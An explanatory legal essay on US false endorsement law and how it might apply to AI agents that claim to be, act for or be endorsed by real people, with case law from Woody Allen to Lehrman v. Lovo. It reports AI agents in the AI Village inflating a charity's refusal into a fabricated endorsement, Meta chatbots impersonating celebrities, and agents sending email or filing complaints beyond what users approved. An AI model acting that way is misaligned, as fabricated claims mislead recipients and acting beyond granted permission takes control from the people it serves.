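# False endorsement law and AI agents that imply authorization

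## What is an AI agent doing when it implies authorization?

False endorsement is a claim under United States trademark law against someone who uses another person's identity in a way that misleads people about affiliation, sponsorship or approval. Performers have brought it against advertisers who hired look-alikes and sound-alikes. People can now be misled in a similar way when an AI agent writes a letter or places an order in someone's name.

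An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or buying goods, with little step-by-step human control. Its developer is the company that built it, and its deployer is the person or business that uses it. One company can be both. People now use AI agents to write, buy, negotiate and file documents in the names of real people and organizations, sometimes without asking them.

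In law, an agent, such as a literary agent or an estate agent, acts for a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf the agent deals with others. The term "principal" also covers someone for whom an agent, human or software, merely claims to act. Implied authorization means words, names, logos or conduct that lead others to believe a principal has permitted the agent to act for it. An agent can create that belief without using the word "authorized", for example through a signature block or an email address that contains a novelist's name. Whether the principal has in fact agreed depends on what passed between the principal and the deployer, not on the message, and the recipient usually cannot see those dealings.

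### Three claims

An agent can claim "I am X", "I act for X" or "X approves of this", and each claim, if false, misleads the recipient in a different way.

An AI agent that says "I am X" can mislead people about who is speaking. *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, an August 2025 Reuters investigation republished by KSL, found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and other stars without permission. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool, and a Meta employee had made at least three. During several weeks of testing, the bots often claimed to be the real actors and artists and often proposed meeting in person. Meta's rules prohibit "direct impersonation", but its spokesman Andy Stone said the characters were acceptable if the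 company had labeled them as parodies, which it had not always done. The employee's two Swift "parody" bots still invited a tester to the singer's home in Nashville.

Such a conversation can harm the user or the celebrity being imitated. Earlier that month Reuters had reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man died after falling on his way to meet a different Meta chatbot, which had invited him to New York. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, worried that a fan who forms a romantic attachment to the bot may go looking for the star. *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, treats the unauthorized use of the celebrities' likenesses as harm that has already happened.

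An agent that says "I act for X" may be open about being software. The recipient's mistake is to think that X sent the agent and will stand behind what it agrees to. A notice that AI wrote the message would help a recipient misled by "I am X", but it would not correct this mistake and could reinforce it, because real people do now send AI assistants on errands. A recipient who believes the claim may disclose confidential plans or ship goods on credit. X may hear from strangers about promises X never made, and X's genuine representatives may find that someone has already been negotiating in their place.

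When an agent says "X approves of this", it speaks for itself or its deployer and uses X as a reference. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how this came about in the AI Village, a project that gives AI models their own computers, internet access and open-ended goals. The operators had asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One agent built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and four Claude models from 2025 began emailing aid organizations to promote it. Only the charity Heifer International replied, declining twice through different representatives.

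One agent reasoned that a polite refusal proved Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". Over tens of further emails, the claim grew from Heifer finding the tool valuable, to a senior director having tested it, to Heifer having fully adopted it, to Heifer deploying it globally. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' written reasoning, and one agent's memory notes recorded both the refusal and the supposed endorsement. This makes it awkward to apply any legal rule that depends on intent. The practical damage was limited because the agents invented most of the addresses for the about 300 emails they attempted in this campaign and a later one for a puzzle game. The behavior also varied by model, and the seven emails Gemini 2.5 Pro sent were all truthful. The operators have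 since told the agents to send no unsolicited email.

Anyone who believes that an agent acts for X will also believe that X approves of what it is doing, but approval doesn't imply authority to act. A charity, for example, can praise a tool without letting the tool's maker negotiate on the charity's behalf. Commercial products can also raise the approval question, as Grammarly's Expert Review did by attaching real experts' names to AI-written editing advice.

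### Four examples

In four invented cases, an agent makes these claims in settings whose differences may matter legally. In the novelist example, an agent tells publishers that it represents a famous novelist who has never heard of it. In the shop example, a shopping agent sells an independent shop's goods and lets buyers think it acts for the shop. In the charity example, an agent writes to officials in a charity's name and sells nothing. In the private person example, an agent sends public comments signed with the name of a citizen who is not well known.

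| Example | Claim | Whom the agent misleads | Whom it may harm | Commercial aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | "I act for X", stated openly | Publishers | Publishers who spend time or money on a false offer; the novelist and any real representative | A publishing deal |
| Shop | "I act for X", by implication | Buyers | Buyers whose orders go wrong; the shop that receives their complaints | Retail sales |
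| Charity | "I act for X", close to "I am X" | Officials | The charity's standing; people whom the officials' decision affects | None |
| Private person | "I am X", by signature | Officials | The citizen; people who sent genuine comments | None |

The charity example makes two claims because an organization can speak only through somebody or something else. A letter in the charity's name therefore purports to come both from the charity and from a writer it authorized. The closest real case is the Heifer emails, which used a charity's name, sold nothing and went to people who might have relied on the name.

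Novelists already have a version of this problem. Writer Beware's *If a Famous Author Calls, Hang Up* (2025), a post on a blog that tracks scams against writers, describes friendly emails signed "Suzanne Collins" or "Stephen King". The supposed novelist later recommends a literary agent, giving a real agent's name and a false address. The supposed agent offers representation if the writer first pays a certain editor to polish the manuscript. Victoria Strauss, the blog's co-founder, posed as a beginner and was asked for $790. Another writer, signed up by a supposed novelist's "marketer", reported spending more than £2,000. A commenter who gives the pen name Katherine Addison described a third variant, the plainest form of "X approves of this", in which a marketing seller cited Addison as a reference. Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages* describes a newer,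 shorter scheme that starts with the false literary agent.

These letters also harm the person whose name appears on them. Postrel, in *A Plague of Mysterious, AI-Written Emails from "Fellow Authors"*, reproduces a flattering note to a children's author signed with the name of Neal Stephenson, who had publicly disowned such emails as "AI slop that I wouldn't be caught dead writing". People run these frauds and use AI to write the letters, so the letters don't prove that an agent would do the same unprompted. The difference can be hard for a recipient to see, and the one in Defector's *What I Learned From My Annoyingly Long Correspondence With Elena Ferrante* was unsure whether a person, a bot or some combination was replying.

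Amazon provides a milder version of the shop example. Angie Chua has sold stationery as Bobo Design Studio since 2016 and never wanted to be on Amazon. In late December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission*, Chua found the studio's whole catalog there after receiving odd orders from an address ending in "buyforme.amazon", many of them for goods that were sold out or that Chua no longer carried. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026) explains that Amazon shows its customers products from other brands' websites, and that a "Buy for Me" button starts an AI agent that buys the item with the customer's stored payment and delivery details. GeekWire noted that the range had grown from 65,000 products to more than 500,000 by November 2025.

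Four other merchants complained to Modern Retail (2026). Amazon replied that the programs, which it is still testing, help businesses reach new customers, and that any business can opt out by email. Amazon's agent does act for the buyer, as the name of the button suggests. Any misleading impression comes from the listing, because a customer might infer from it that the shop chose to be there. The agent in the shop example itself misleads buyers, who take it for the shop's own representative.

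In a disputed case in Southern California, private people's names may have been attached to comments they didn't authorize. In June 2025 the region's air pollution authority considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances, then dropped it. Government Technology reported that more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a self-described AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency staff wrote to 172 of the named commenters. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that five answered, of whom two confirmed their letters and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Three denials in five replies are enough to justify a proper investigation, but not to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Planning Magazine describes similar allegations in the San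 Francisco Bay Area, where Sierra Club adviser Dylan Plummer feared that AI comments would lead officials to discount everyone's.

### The same acts, with permission

An agent can do nearly everything in the charity and private person examples lawfully if the principal has agreed. Koebler (2026), in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, reports on Joe Thomas, who owns an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina. His agent, which he calls Baby Mia, runs on Meta's Muse, handles his email and posts videos for the company. When he gave it access to his Facebook pages, Meta's moderation system mistook the agent for a hacker and disabled the accounts. The agent then complained to two federal agencies, contacted the FBI, emailed journalists and arranged a call with Senator Tim Scott's office. Thomas says it also filed his lawsuit, which seeks $75,000 from Meta, without his help.

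Here the agent's claim to act for Thomas was true. The senator's office had more to go on than the agent's word. A privacy release gave the office permission to use Thomas's information, and the office listed the agent on the case as his AI assistant. Most publishers, shoppers and clerks have no such form. Meta's mistaken lockout shows the opposite error, in which a permitted agent looks like an intruder.

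Permission can also be partial. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without approval. If the claim is accurate, the user had given ChatGPT access to the account but not permission to send the email. The FBI would have received an email from the user's address, with nothing to show that the user had not sent it.

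### The law that might apply

False endorsement, which courts also call false association, is a claim under section 43(a)(1)(A) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Trademark disputes usually concern a mark, meaning a word, name, symbol or device that identifies the source of goods or services. In a false endorsement case, the plaintiff's own identity serves as the mark. The test is likelihood of confusion, meaning whether the defendant's use would probably mislead an appreciable number of the relevant people. Under a rule called nominative fair use, a business may use another's mark to refer to the mark's owner if the use does not suggest sponsorship. A shopping service that accurately names the shops it buys from would rely on that rule.

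In the United Kingdom the nearest equivalent is passing off, a tort (a civil wrong over which the victim can sue) in which a misrepresentation damages another's goodwill. Goodwill is the attraction of a name or reputation that brings in customers. The novelist and the shop have it, but the unknown citizen almost certainly does not.

The right of publicity is a US state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness or other marks of identity. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California's version has an exception for work that is entirely new, but he doubted that Meta's celebrity bots qualified because they just used the stars' images. Digital replica laws and bills are narrower and cover highly realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or visual likeness. Meta's photorealistic pictures of actors fit that description far more easily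 than a plain email does. SAG-AFTRA has pushed for a federal digital replica law. Other rules target impersonation itself.

Agency law governs when one person's acts bind another. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, principals are bound when their own conduct led others reasonably to believe the agent was authorized. An agent's claim to be authorized does not, by itself, count as the principal's conduct. In a passage that Willison quotes, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. On that view, the deployer is the principal of the agent in the novelist example.

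## What must someone prove to win a false endorsement claim in the United States?

Section 43(a)(1)(A), in the U.S. Code's *False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden*, covers false endorsement without using the term. It prohibits using a name, symbol or misleading statement in connection with goods or services if the use is likely to confuse people about an "affiliation, connection, or association" with someone else, or about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of goods, services or commercial activities. An agent that says "I act for X" claims an affiliation, one that says "X approves of this" claims approval, and one that says "I am X" misstates the origin of whatever it offers.

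The plaintiff must prove an identity that works as a mark, a use of it in commerce, a likelihood of confusion, and a commercial interest that the confusion injures. The provision does not require an intent to deceive, so the absence of any stated intention in the AI Village agents' reasoning would not by itself defeat a claim.

### The elements

A person's identity, such as a name, face or voice, works as a mark when people recognize it and take it as a sign of who makes or endorses a product. A voice that is only the product being sold does not qualify, so the judge in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* dismissed the trademark claims of two voice actors against a company that sold AI clones of their voices.

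The Lanham Act defines "commerce" as all commerce that Congress may regulate, which easily includes a business email sent across state lines. The requirement of a connection with "any goods or services" is harder to meet, and it matters most in the charity and private person examples, where the agent sells nothing.

Most plaintiffs win or lose on whether they can prove confusion. A plaintiff can get an injunction, a court order to stop, without showing that anyone was actually fooled. Damages are harder to get. In the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York, a plaintiff seeking damages must show either actual confusion or intentional deception, from which the court may presume confusion.

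The commercial interest requirement comes from *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), a Supreme Court case about false advertising. Static Control made chips that let other firms refill and resell Lexmark's printer cartridges, and it accused Lexmark of telling those firms the chips were illegal. Read literally, the statute lets anyone sue who believes the false statement has harmed them or probably will, but the Court read it more narrowly. Lynch (2023) explains in *Souza v. Exotic Island Enterprises, Inc* that a plaintiff must have a commercial interest in reputation or sales, and the injury must flow directly from the deception. A shopper who buys a disappointing product cannot sue under the Act, and neither can a business whose supplier tricks it into buying inferior goods.

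As a result, the publishers in the novelist example probably have no claim under section 43(a), even though the agent deceives them, while the novelist probably has one and may not know about the emails.

Courts have not fully settled whether *Lexmark* governs false endorsement as well as false advertising. The Fourth Circuit applied it to both in *Belmora v. Bayer* (2016). *Models' false endorsement claims fail for want of recognition, bad survey* (2021), a post on the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet's blog, notes that *Lexmark* has "crept into" this part of the statute through false endorsement cases and raises the question of whether courts will now require the same proof of causation in ordinary trademark suits.

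### A look-alike, a sound-alike and a robot

Courts built the modern claim in cases where advertisers imitated a celebrity without using the celebrity's name. In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a video rental chain advertised with a photograph of a Woody Allen look-alike at a shop counter with cassettes of Allen's films. New York's privacy statute protects a person's "portrait or picture", and a photograph of a different man was not obviously a portrait of Allen. The Lanham Act avoided that difficulty because Allen only had to show that readers would probably think he was involved. The court compared a celebrity's investment in a name and face to a business's investment in a trademark, and granted Allen an injunction.

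Tom Waits brought a false endorsement claim over a radio commercial for Doritos. He refused all advertising work and often said so in interviews. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke wrote the commercial, inspired by his song "Step Right Up", a parody of advertising, and hired a singer who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The agency's producer knew of Waits's policy because Waits had already turned down a Diet Coke commercial. On the day of release, an agency executive phoned a lawyer but described only the "feeling" of the music and did not mention that the singer sounded like Waits. The commercial ran on more than 250 stations, and many witnesses testified that they had believed the singer was Waits.

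A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for misappropriation of his voice, a claim under California's right of publicity, and another $100,000 for false endorsement. In *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (Boochever, 1992), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, struck out the $100,000 because it paid Waits a second time for the market value of his services, and Waits did not object. The court upheld the rest, including $200,000 for injury to his feelings, $75,000 for injury to his goodwill and future publicity value, and his attorneys' fees under the Lanham Act.

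Almost all the money therefore came from state law. The federal ruling has lasting importance because it allowed Waits to sue even though he did not compete with the snack company. Boochever pointed out that a supposed endorser rarely competes with the advertiser, yet is the person best placed to object.

*White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (Goodwin, 1992), decided by the same court a week earlier, went further. Samsung's advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside the game board from *Wheel of Fortune*, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, the show's hostess, had not agreed to the advertisement, although other celebrities in the series had agreed to theirs and were paid. The court held that a jury should decide her false endorsement and common-law publicity claims. The defendants argued that the advertisement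 was a protected parody, but Judge Goodwin answered that its main message was "buy Samsung VCRs". One of the three judges dissented on both claims. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

### The confusion factors, reworded for people

Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for judging confusion, though the lists overlap heavily. Judges wrote them for competing products, so courts have had to adapt them to claims about a person's endorsement. Goodwin did this with the Ninth Circuit's eight factors.

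| Factor | Meaning when the "mark" is a person | Finding for Vanna White |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | How well the audience knows the person | Strong |
| Relatedness of the goods | How close the source of the person's fame is to what the defendant sells | Close: television fame and video recorders |
| Similarity of the marks | How closely the imitation resembles the person | Mixed: the details pointed to White, but the figure was plainly a robot |
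| Actual confusion | Whether anyone really took the person to be involved | Against White, who had no evidence |
| Marketing channels | Whether the person and the defendant reach the public in the same way | For White, who had appeared in similar poses in magazines |
| Buyers' care | How closely buyers are likely to check | For White: few people investigate who endorses a video recorder |
| Defendant's intent | Whether the defendant hoped to profit from confusion | A jury could find for White |
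| Expansion of product lines | Whether the parties' businesses may converge | Not relevant |

The audience in the first row is the defendant's audience, not the general public. Willamette Law Online's *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music v. A.V.E.L.A* (2015), which summarizes a later Ninth Circuit case about Bob Marley merchandise, describes the factor as recognition among the people the defendant's product is intended for. A poet most Americans couldn't name may therefore have a strong mark when the product is intended for poetry editors.

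Judges use the factors to decide whether people are likely to be confused, and do not simply add them up. A single weak factor can defeat a claim. For people who are not famous, that factor has usually been recognition.

### How the models lost

Since the 2010s, professional models have brought many suits against strip clubs that used their photographs in advertisements without permission. In *Electra v. 59 Murray* (2021), eleven models sued the owners of New York clubs whose outside contractors had made and published the advertisements with pictures shot for other companies. The models' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Golaszewski, 2021), a request that the Supreme Court hear the case, reprints the trial and appeal rulings.

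No one disputed that the models had never agreed to be associated with the clubs, and the trial judge accepted that the advertisements were misleading. Only Carmen Electra won her Lanham Act claim. She had starred in films and television shows, and the clubs' own lawyers conceded that people might recognize her from a picture alone. The other ten listed magazines and brands they had worked for, but had no evidence that anyone recognized them as a result. They gave their social media followings as of May 2018, which did not show how well known they had been when the advertisements appeared.

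Electra received an injunction but no damages. She had not proved actual confusion. She had not proved bad faith either, because the clubs had asked their contractors for suitable pictures and never for a picture of her.

The models' survey might have filled the gap. Their expert, Martin Buncher, questioned New York men who had visited a strip club in the previous two years, and more than 90 percent of them believed the models had agreed to promote the clubs or appear in the advertisements. The judge excluded the survey, partly because of its design. Buncher used only three of the 37 images and gave respondents no way to answer "I don't know". In one question, they had to choose whether the models "might" or "would not" take part in the events described in the advertising, and 86 percent chose "might", although the advertisements described no events.

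Buncher's more basic error was measuring the wrong belief. People who assume that a model agreed to pose for an ad are usually right, but they need not think that she personally recommends the club. Only one of 636 open-ended responses named a plaintiff, Electra, and that respondent mistook another model for Paris Hilton. Buncher conceded that the model's identity was not a significant factor.

The Second Circuit agreed on the Lanham Act claims. In *Souza v. Exotic Island* (2023), it applied the same reasoning to eight models whose pictures had promoted a club in Newburgh, New York. Their best single-year modeling incomes ranged from roughly $18,300 to $107,000, and one model had been *Playboy*'s Playmate of the Year. This time Buncher surveyed 812 club customers, and almost half felt they recognized the models "in some manner". The trial judge excluded those answers too, because there was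 no control group and because respondents seemed to recognize models whose full faces were not visible about as readily as the others.

Elsewhere in the survey, 75 percent agreed that all the women had consented to sponsor, endorse or promote the club. Again there was no "don't know" option, and respondents had to judge all the women together. Lynch acknowledged that other judges might have let a jury hear this evidence and left the clubs to attack it in cross-examination. He also said that recognition, actual confusion and bad faith, the three factors that decided this case, need not decide every similar one. *Second Circuit signals some minimal flexibility on Polaroid analysis in another strip* (2023), also on Tushnet's blog, describes the ruling as a slight loosening of the Polaroid analysis. The ruling has not helped models much. In a later order the same year, the Second Circuit (2023)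 treated *Electra* and *Souza* as ruling out similar arguments from another group.

A better survey would show one group the real message and a second group the same message without the disputed name or claim. It would ask both groups who, if anyone, had approved the offer, and allow people to say they didn't know. The difference between the groups' answers measures the effect of the disputed name or claim. If 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second believe the person approved, that effect is about 30 percentage points.

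Golaszewski, an advocate for the losing side in *Electra*, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the Second Circuit had turned one factor into a fame requirement that Congress never wrote. The petition cited trial courts elsewhere that ask only whether the plaintiff has a commercial interest in the identity, or at least a present intent to develop one. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, so the disagreement remains. Golaszewski overstated the ruling by saying that it protected only world-renowned celebrities, but the objection to a fame requirement still has some force because the statute does not mention celebrity.

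### When a disclaimer helps

A disclaimer can prevent liability if it corrects the particular mistake people would otherwise make. In *Consumers Union v. General Signal* (1983), a vacuum cleaner company's commercials quoted praise from *Consumer Reports* and stated that the magazine was not affiliated with the company and did not endorse its products. The Second Circuit lifted an injunction against the commercials. The quotation was genuine, and the disclaimer directly contradicted the one false inference viewers might draw from it.

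A vague disclaimer does less to prevent confusion. One version of the Woody Allen advertisement carried small print crediting an agency for celebrity look-alikes. Readers who noticed it would learn that the man was a look-alike, but could still think Allen had approved the advertisement. The court allowed the look-alike to keep working in advertisements if a bold disclaimer, or the rest of the advertisement, made it clear that Allen was not involved.

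The Second Circuit became more demanding four years after the vacuum cleaner case. Showtime had used its cable rival HBO's name in advertising slogans and wanted to rely on disclaimers. In *Home Box Office v. Showtime* (1987), the court held that a company in Showtime's position must produce evidence that its disclaimers would significantly reduce confusion.

A line reading "This message was written by AI" has the same weakness as the look-alike credit, because it doesn't address whether the novelist authorized the message. "I am not authorized by the novelist" would address that, but an agent can hardly include it and then offer the novelist's next book. A denial in the same email as the offer is at best confusing. A correction sent a week later may limit the damage, but it wouldn't undo what the publisher believed and did in the meantime.

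### The novelist, factor by factor

Suppose an AI agent emails thirty publishers, says it represents a famous novelist, and offers them a new book. The strength of the mark favors the novelist as clearly as it favored Vanna White, since editors know the novelist's name and would reply because of it.

The goods are very closely related, because the novelist is famous for books and the AI agent is offering a book. Similarity also favors the novelist, because the agent uses the novelist's actual name, while Samsung used a robot that hinted at White. The agent also uses the same marketing channel as real literary agents.

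The novelist should find it easier to prove actual confusion than the models did. Nobody knew which club customers had seen the advertisements or what they had thought, but here every message has a named recipient, and some recipients will have answered. A reply that proposes a meeting or asks about terms shows what one publisher believed. Such a reply would also help the novelist claim damages as well as an injunction.

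The agent's best argument is that publishers are careful professionals. An editor knows how to reach the novelist's usual representative and would check before signing a contract, so a completed deal is unlikely. But the editor could still be confused earlier, and disclose a budget or tell colleagues that the novelist is looking for a new publisher. Some courts count confusion even if it clears up before any sale.

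The deployer's intent depends on the instructions it gave the agent. A deployer who tells the agent to use the novelist's name is trying to profit from confusion. A deployer who asks only for a publishing deal, and whose agent decides to use the name, looks more like the strip clubs, which had not asked for anyone in particular but had failed to check. That would weaken the intent factor and perhaps the claim for damages, but the novelist could still show a likelihood of confusion on the other factors. The expansion factor adds little, as in White's case.

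The novelist also has the kind of commercial interest that *Lexmark* requires. The novelist's publisher may hesitate over the next contract after hearing about the emails, and other publishers may think the novelist unreliable. The novelist would need evidence of a lost deal to recover for it. In *Souza*, the models said that being associated with a strip club could ruin their careers, but they could not identify a job they had lost or a potential client who had seen the posts. That part of the ruling concerned false advertising, but a court might well expect similar proof here.

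### The same email for an unknown writer

The claim is weaker in most respects if the agent instead says it represents an unknown writer. Editors would not recognize the name, and the writer has no fame that could relate to the book. A deployer who picks an obscure name is not trying to exploit its reputation. A court that followed *Electra* closely would probably reject the claim because people do not infer an endorsement from a face they don't recognize.

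But the models' photographs appeared without their names, and the Second Circuit gave this as one reason for examining how prominent they were. An email that reads "I represent Jane Smith" identifies her. An editor who has never heard of her can still wrongly believe that she hired the agent, which is a mistake about affiliation. Recognition was a sensible test of whether a photograph without a name implied anything, but it is a poorer test for an explicit claim to represent someone.

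Lynch's reasoning would still be a problem for Smith. Recognition mattered in *Souza* because it helped show whether the plaintiff's own goodwill had influenced customers. Lynch accepted that customers could have been deceived if they went to the club expecting to meet the women in the pictures, but they would have been just as disappointed if the pictures had shown other attractive strangers. An editor who believes that the agent has an unknown client named Jane Smith may be in much the same position, since another made-up client would have served the agent equally well.

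Smith's chances therefore depend on whether she is trying to sell her writing, and on where she sues. If she has a manuscript out with publishers, the false agent could harm her by offering it on bad terms or annoying the editors she hopes to reach. A court that requires only a present intent to earn money from one's identity might let her proceed. If she has never written a book and does not plan to, she has no commercial interest for the Lanham Act to protect.

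State law may give a plaintiff who is not famous a better chance. New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, whether or not the person is famous. In *Electra*, six of the ten models who lost under the Lanham Act won on liability under the New York law. But plaintiffs must sue within one year of first publication, and in *Souza* that limit defeated most of the state claims.

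### What is the claim supposed to protect?

The gap between the novelist and Jane Smith follows from the usual account of trademark law, in which it protects buyers from confusion and businesses from losing the goodwill they have built. In *Navigating the Identity Thicket* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2022), Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this account omits a "lost theory of personality," under which trademark law also protects people's control over their own identities, for reasons of autonomy and dignity as well as money.

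Rothman's evidence includes older decisions that stopped businesses from using people's names without permission. It also includes the Lanham Act's bar on registering a trademark that consists of a living person's name, portrait or signature without that person's written consent. The registration office can apply this rule without finding that buyers would be confused. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the rule against a free speech challenge, relying on a long tradition of restricting trademarks made from other people's names.

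Rothman's theory fits the facts of false endorsement better than the official explanation. Waits objected because the commercial made him look like a hypocrite, and the largest part of his compensation was for his hurt feelings. He had to recover that part under California law because the federal claim did not clearly cover it. The theory would also give Jane Smith a better argument, since an unknown person has as much interest as a novelist in not having a stranger speak for them. But it is a scholar's reading, and *Souza* supports the opposite view. In that case, Lynch assigns personal dignity to privacy law and reserves the Lanham Act for goodwill.

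Other scholars think the claim already reaches too far. In *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010), Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna argued that trademark law should concentrate on confusion about who makes a product or is responsible for its quality. A shopper who wrongly thinks a singer approved a bag of corn chips may still get exactly the chips they expected. On this view, other false suggestions of sponsorship should matter only if they affect what people buy. Under that rule, Waits would have had to prove more, and White's case would have been very difficult.

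The claim is also somewhat circular. People assume advertisers need permission to use a celebrity, partly because they know celebrities sue. Courts then treat that assumption as confusion, which gives advertisers more reason to seek permission and the public more reason to expect it. The high percentages in Buncher's surveys may reflect little more than that expectation.

These criticisms are much weaker against an agent that claims to represent someone. If an agent offers a publisher a famous novelist's next book, the publisher cares a great deal whether the novelist has agreed to write it, and will not get what it bargained for if the novelist has not. The publisher is mistaken about who is responsible for the offer, which is close to the kind of confusion over which Lemley and McKenna would still allow claims. Their criticisms would be stronger if the agent merely mentioned that the novelist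 liked its software.

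## How have courts treated AI products that use real people's and companies' identities?

Judges in New York have started to apply section 43(a) to companies whose AI products clone voices or put real names on machine-written text. One judge dismissed such a claim and another let one proceed. Both were ruling on motions to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. In a third dispute, the plaintiff did not sue under the Lanham Act. None of the three cases has gone to trial.

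### Two voices sold under invented names

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York. In October 2019 a client on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. He promised that the recordings were for internal use only. In May 2020 another client paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings meant for "research purposes" and, when Lehrman asked, guaranteed not to use them for anything else.

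Both clients turned out to be from Lovo, a company that sells subscriptions to software that reads text aloud in lifelike voices. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They then found that Lovo was selling a clone of it as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". They allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, and that Lovo played Sage's real voice alongside the clone in a pitch to investors. Lovo replied that it had permission, that sales of the two voices were negligible and that it had removed them. The actors say both voices stayed available.

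Judge Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, dismissed the Lanham Act claims but rejected two of Lovo's arguments. Lovo argued that the Act does not protect a voice on its own. Oetken disagreed because the Act covers any "name, symbol, or device", courts had already applied that phrase to faces, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. Lovo also argued that Lehrman and Sage were not celebrities. Oetken answered that the Act does not require celebrity, and that it was enough for the actors to allege that clients recognized and sought out their voices. The models in *Electra* and *Souza* lost on recognition at a later stage, when they needed evidence of it.

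Lehrman and Sage lost because Oetken held that the Lanham Act would protect their voices only if the voices served mainly to identify who was behind a product. Clients hired the actors to read scripts and paid partly for their tone and delivery, so their voices were the service on sale. Oetken compared the voices to product design, which a company can claim as a mark only if buyers have come to associate it with one maker. Lawyers call this association secondary meaning. The actors had not alleged the facts that usually establish it, such as advertising spending or consumer studies.

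The claim would have failed even if the plaintiffs had been more famous. Oetken relied on *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990), in which Babe Ruth's daughters objected to a baseball calendar that contained three photographs of their father. Ruth was easily recognized, but the Second Circuit held that the photographs showed what was in the calendar and did not indicate who had made or sponsored it. A New Jersey court declined to protect Elvis Presley's likeness in general, but it thought that one image, of Presley in a jumpsuit with a microphone, probably did work as a mark because advertising had made it familiar.

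In this ruling, Oetken rejected the ideas that a voice can never be a mark and that only celebrities can sue. Because he found no protectable mark, he never decided whether anyone was likely to be confused. The ruling therefore doesn't support the claim that voice clones don't mislead people.

The judge was cautious because a broader rule might let Lehrman sue a newcomer to voice acting for working in their own voice, if it happened to sound like his. The Lanham Act does not require intent to copy or an exact match.

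Owners can also transfer trademark rights, including rights in a person's name or likeness. The explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later won claims against his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her own business. A judge ordered a social media influencer to hand over control of her accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, although an appeals court set aside part of that ruling. An actor who owned their voice as a mark could permanently sell the mark and then need the buyer's permission to work. This complicates Rothman's argument that trademark law should protect personal autonomy, because people may be restricted by rights they have sold.

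Oetken contrasted the actors' claim with *Allen v. National Video*, which involved a celebrity look-alike. A defendant who is "pretending to be Woody Allen" takes the goodwill attached to Allen's identity, and a court can stop that with little harm to competition or free speech. Someone who does the same work as a famous performer and happens to look like him does not take that performer's goodwill.

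The contrast fits the imagined newcomer better than it fits Lovo, because the resemblance between Lovo's voice and Lehrman's was not accidental. But Lovo sold the voice under a made-up name and did not tell customers that Lehrman was speaking or that he approved. False endorsement law concerns what the audience believes about the person's involvement.

Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, welcomes Judge Oetken's attention to the purposes of trademark law. She sees the ruling as part of a trend since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle, in which courts limit trademark claims by asking whether anyone used the disputed sign as a mark. She thinks the celebrity cases fit that approach better than Oetken suggested, at least in advertising, because the endorsement is itself a service and the celebrity's identity shows who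 is providing it.

### What the voice actors kept

The actors did better under state law. Oetken let them continue under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, the statute that had helped some of the models in *Electra*. Lovo argued that because the legislature had added protection for digital replicas of dead people in 2021, it must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a living person's "portrait", so the legislature had no need to add the living. The invented names did not protect Lovo either, because the statute covers a person's voice whatever name the seller gives it.

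The statute's one-year deadline, which hurt the models in *Souza*, starts again with each new publication. Oetken thought Lovo's software might restart the deadline because it kept producing new recordings in the actors' voices, while older cases had involved a fixed photograph or commercial. Someone could make the same argument against an agent that writes new sales emails in their name every week.

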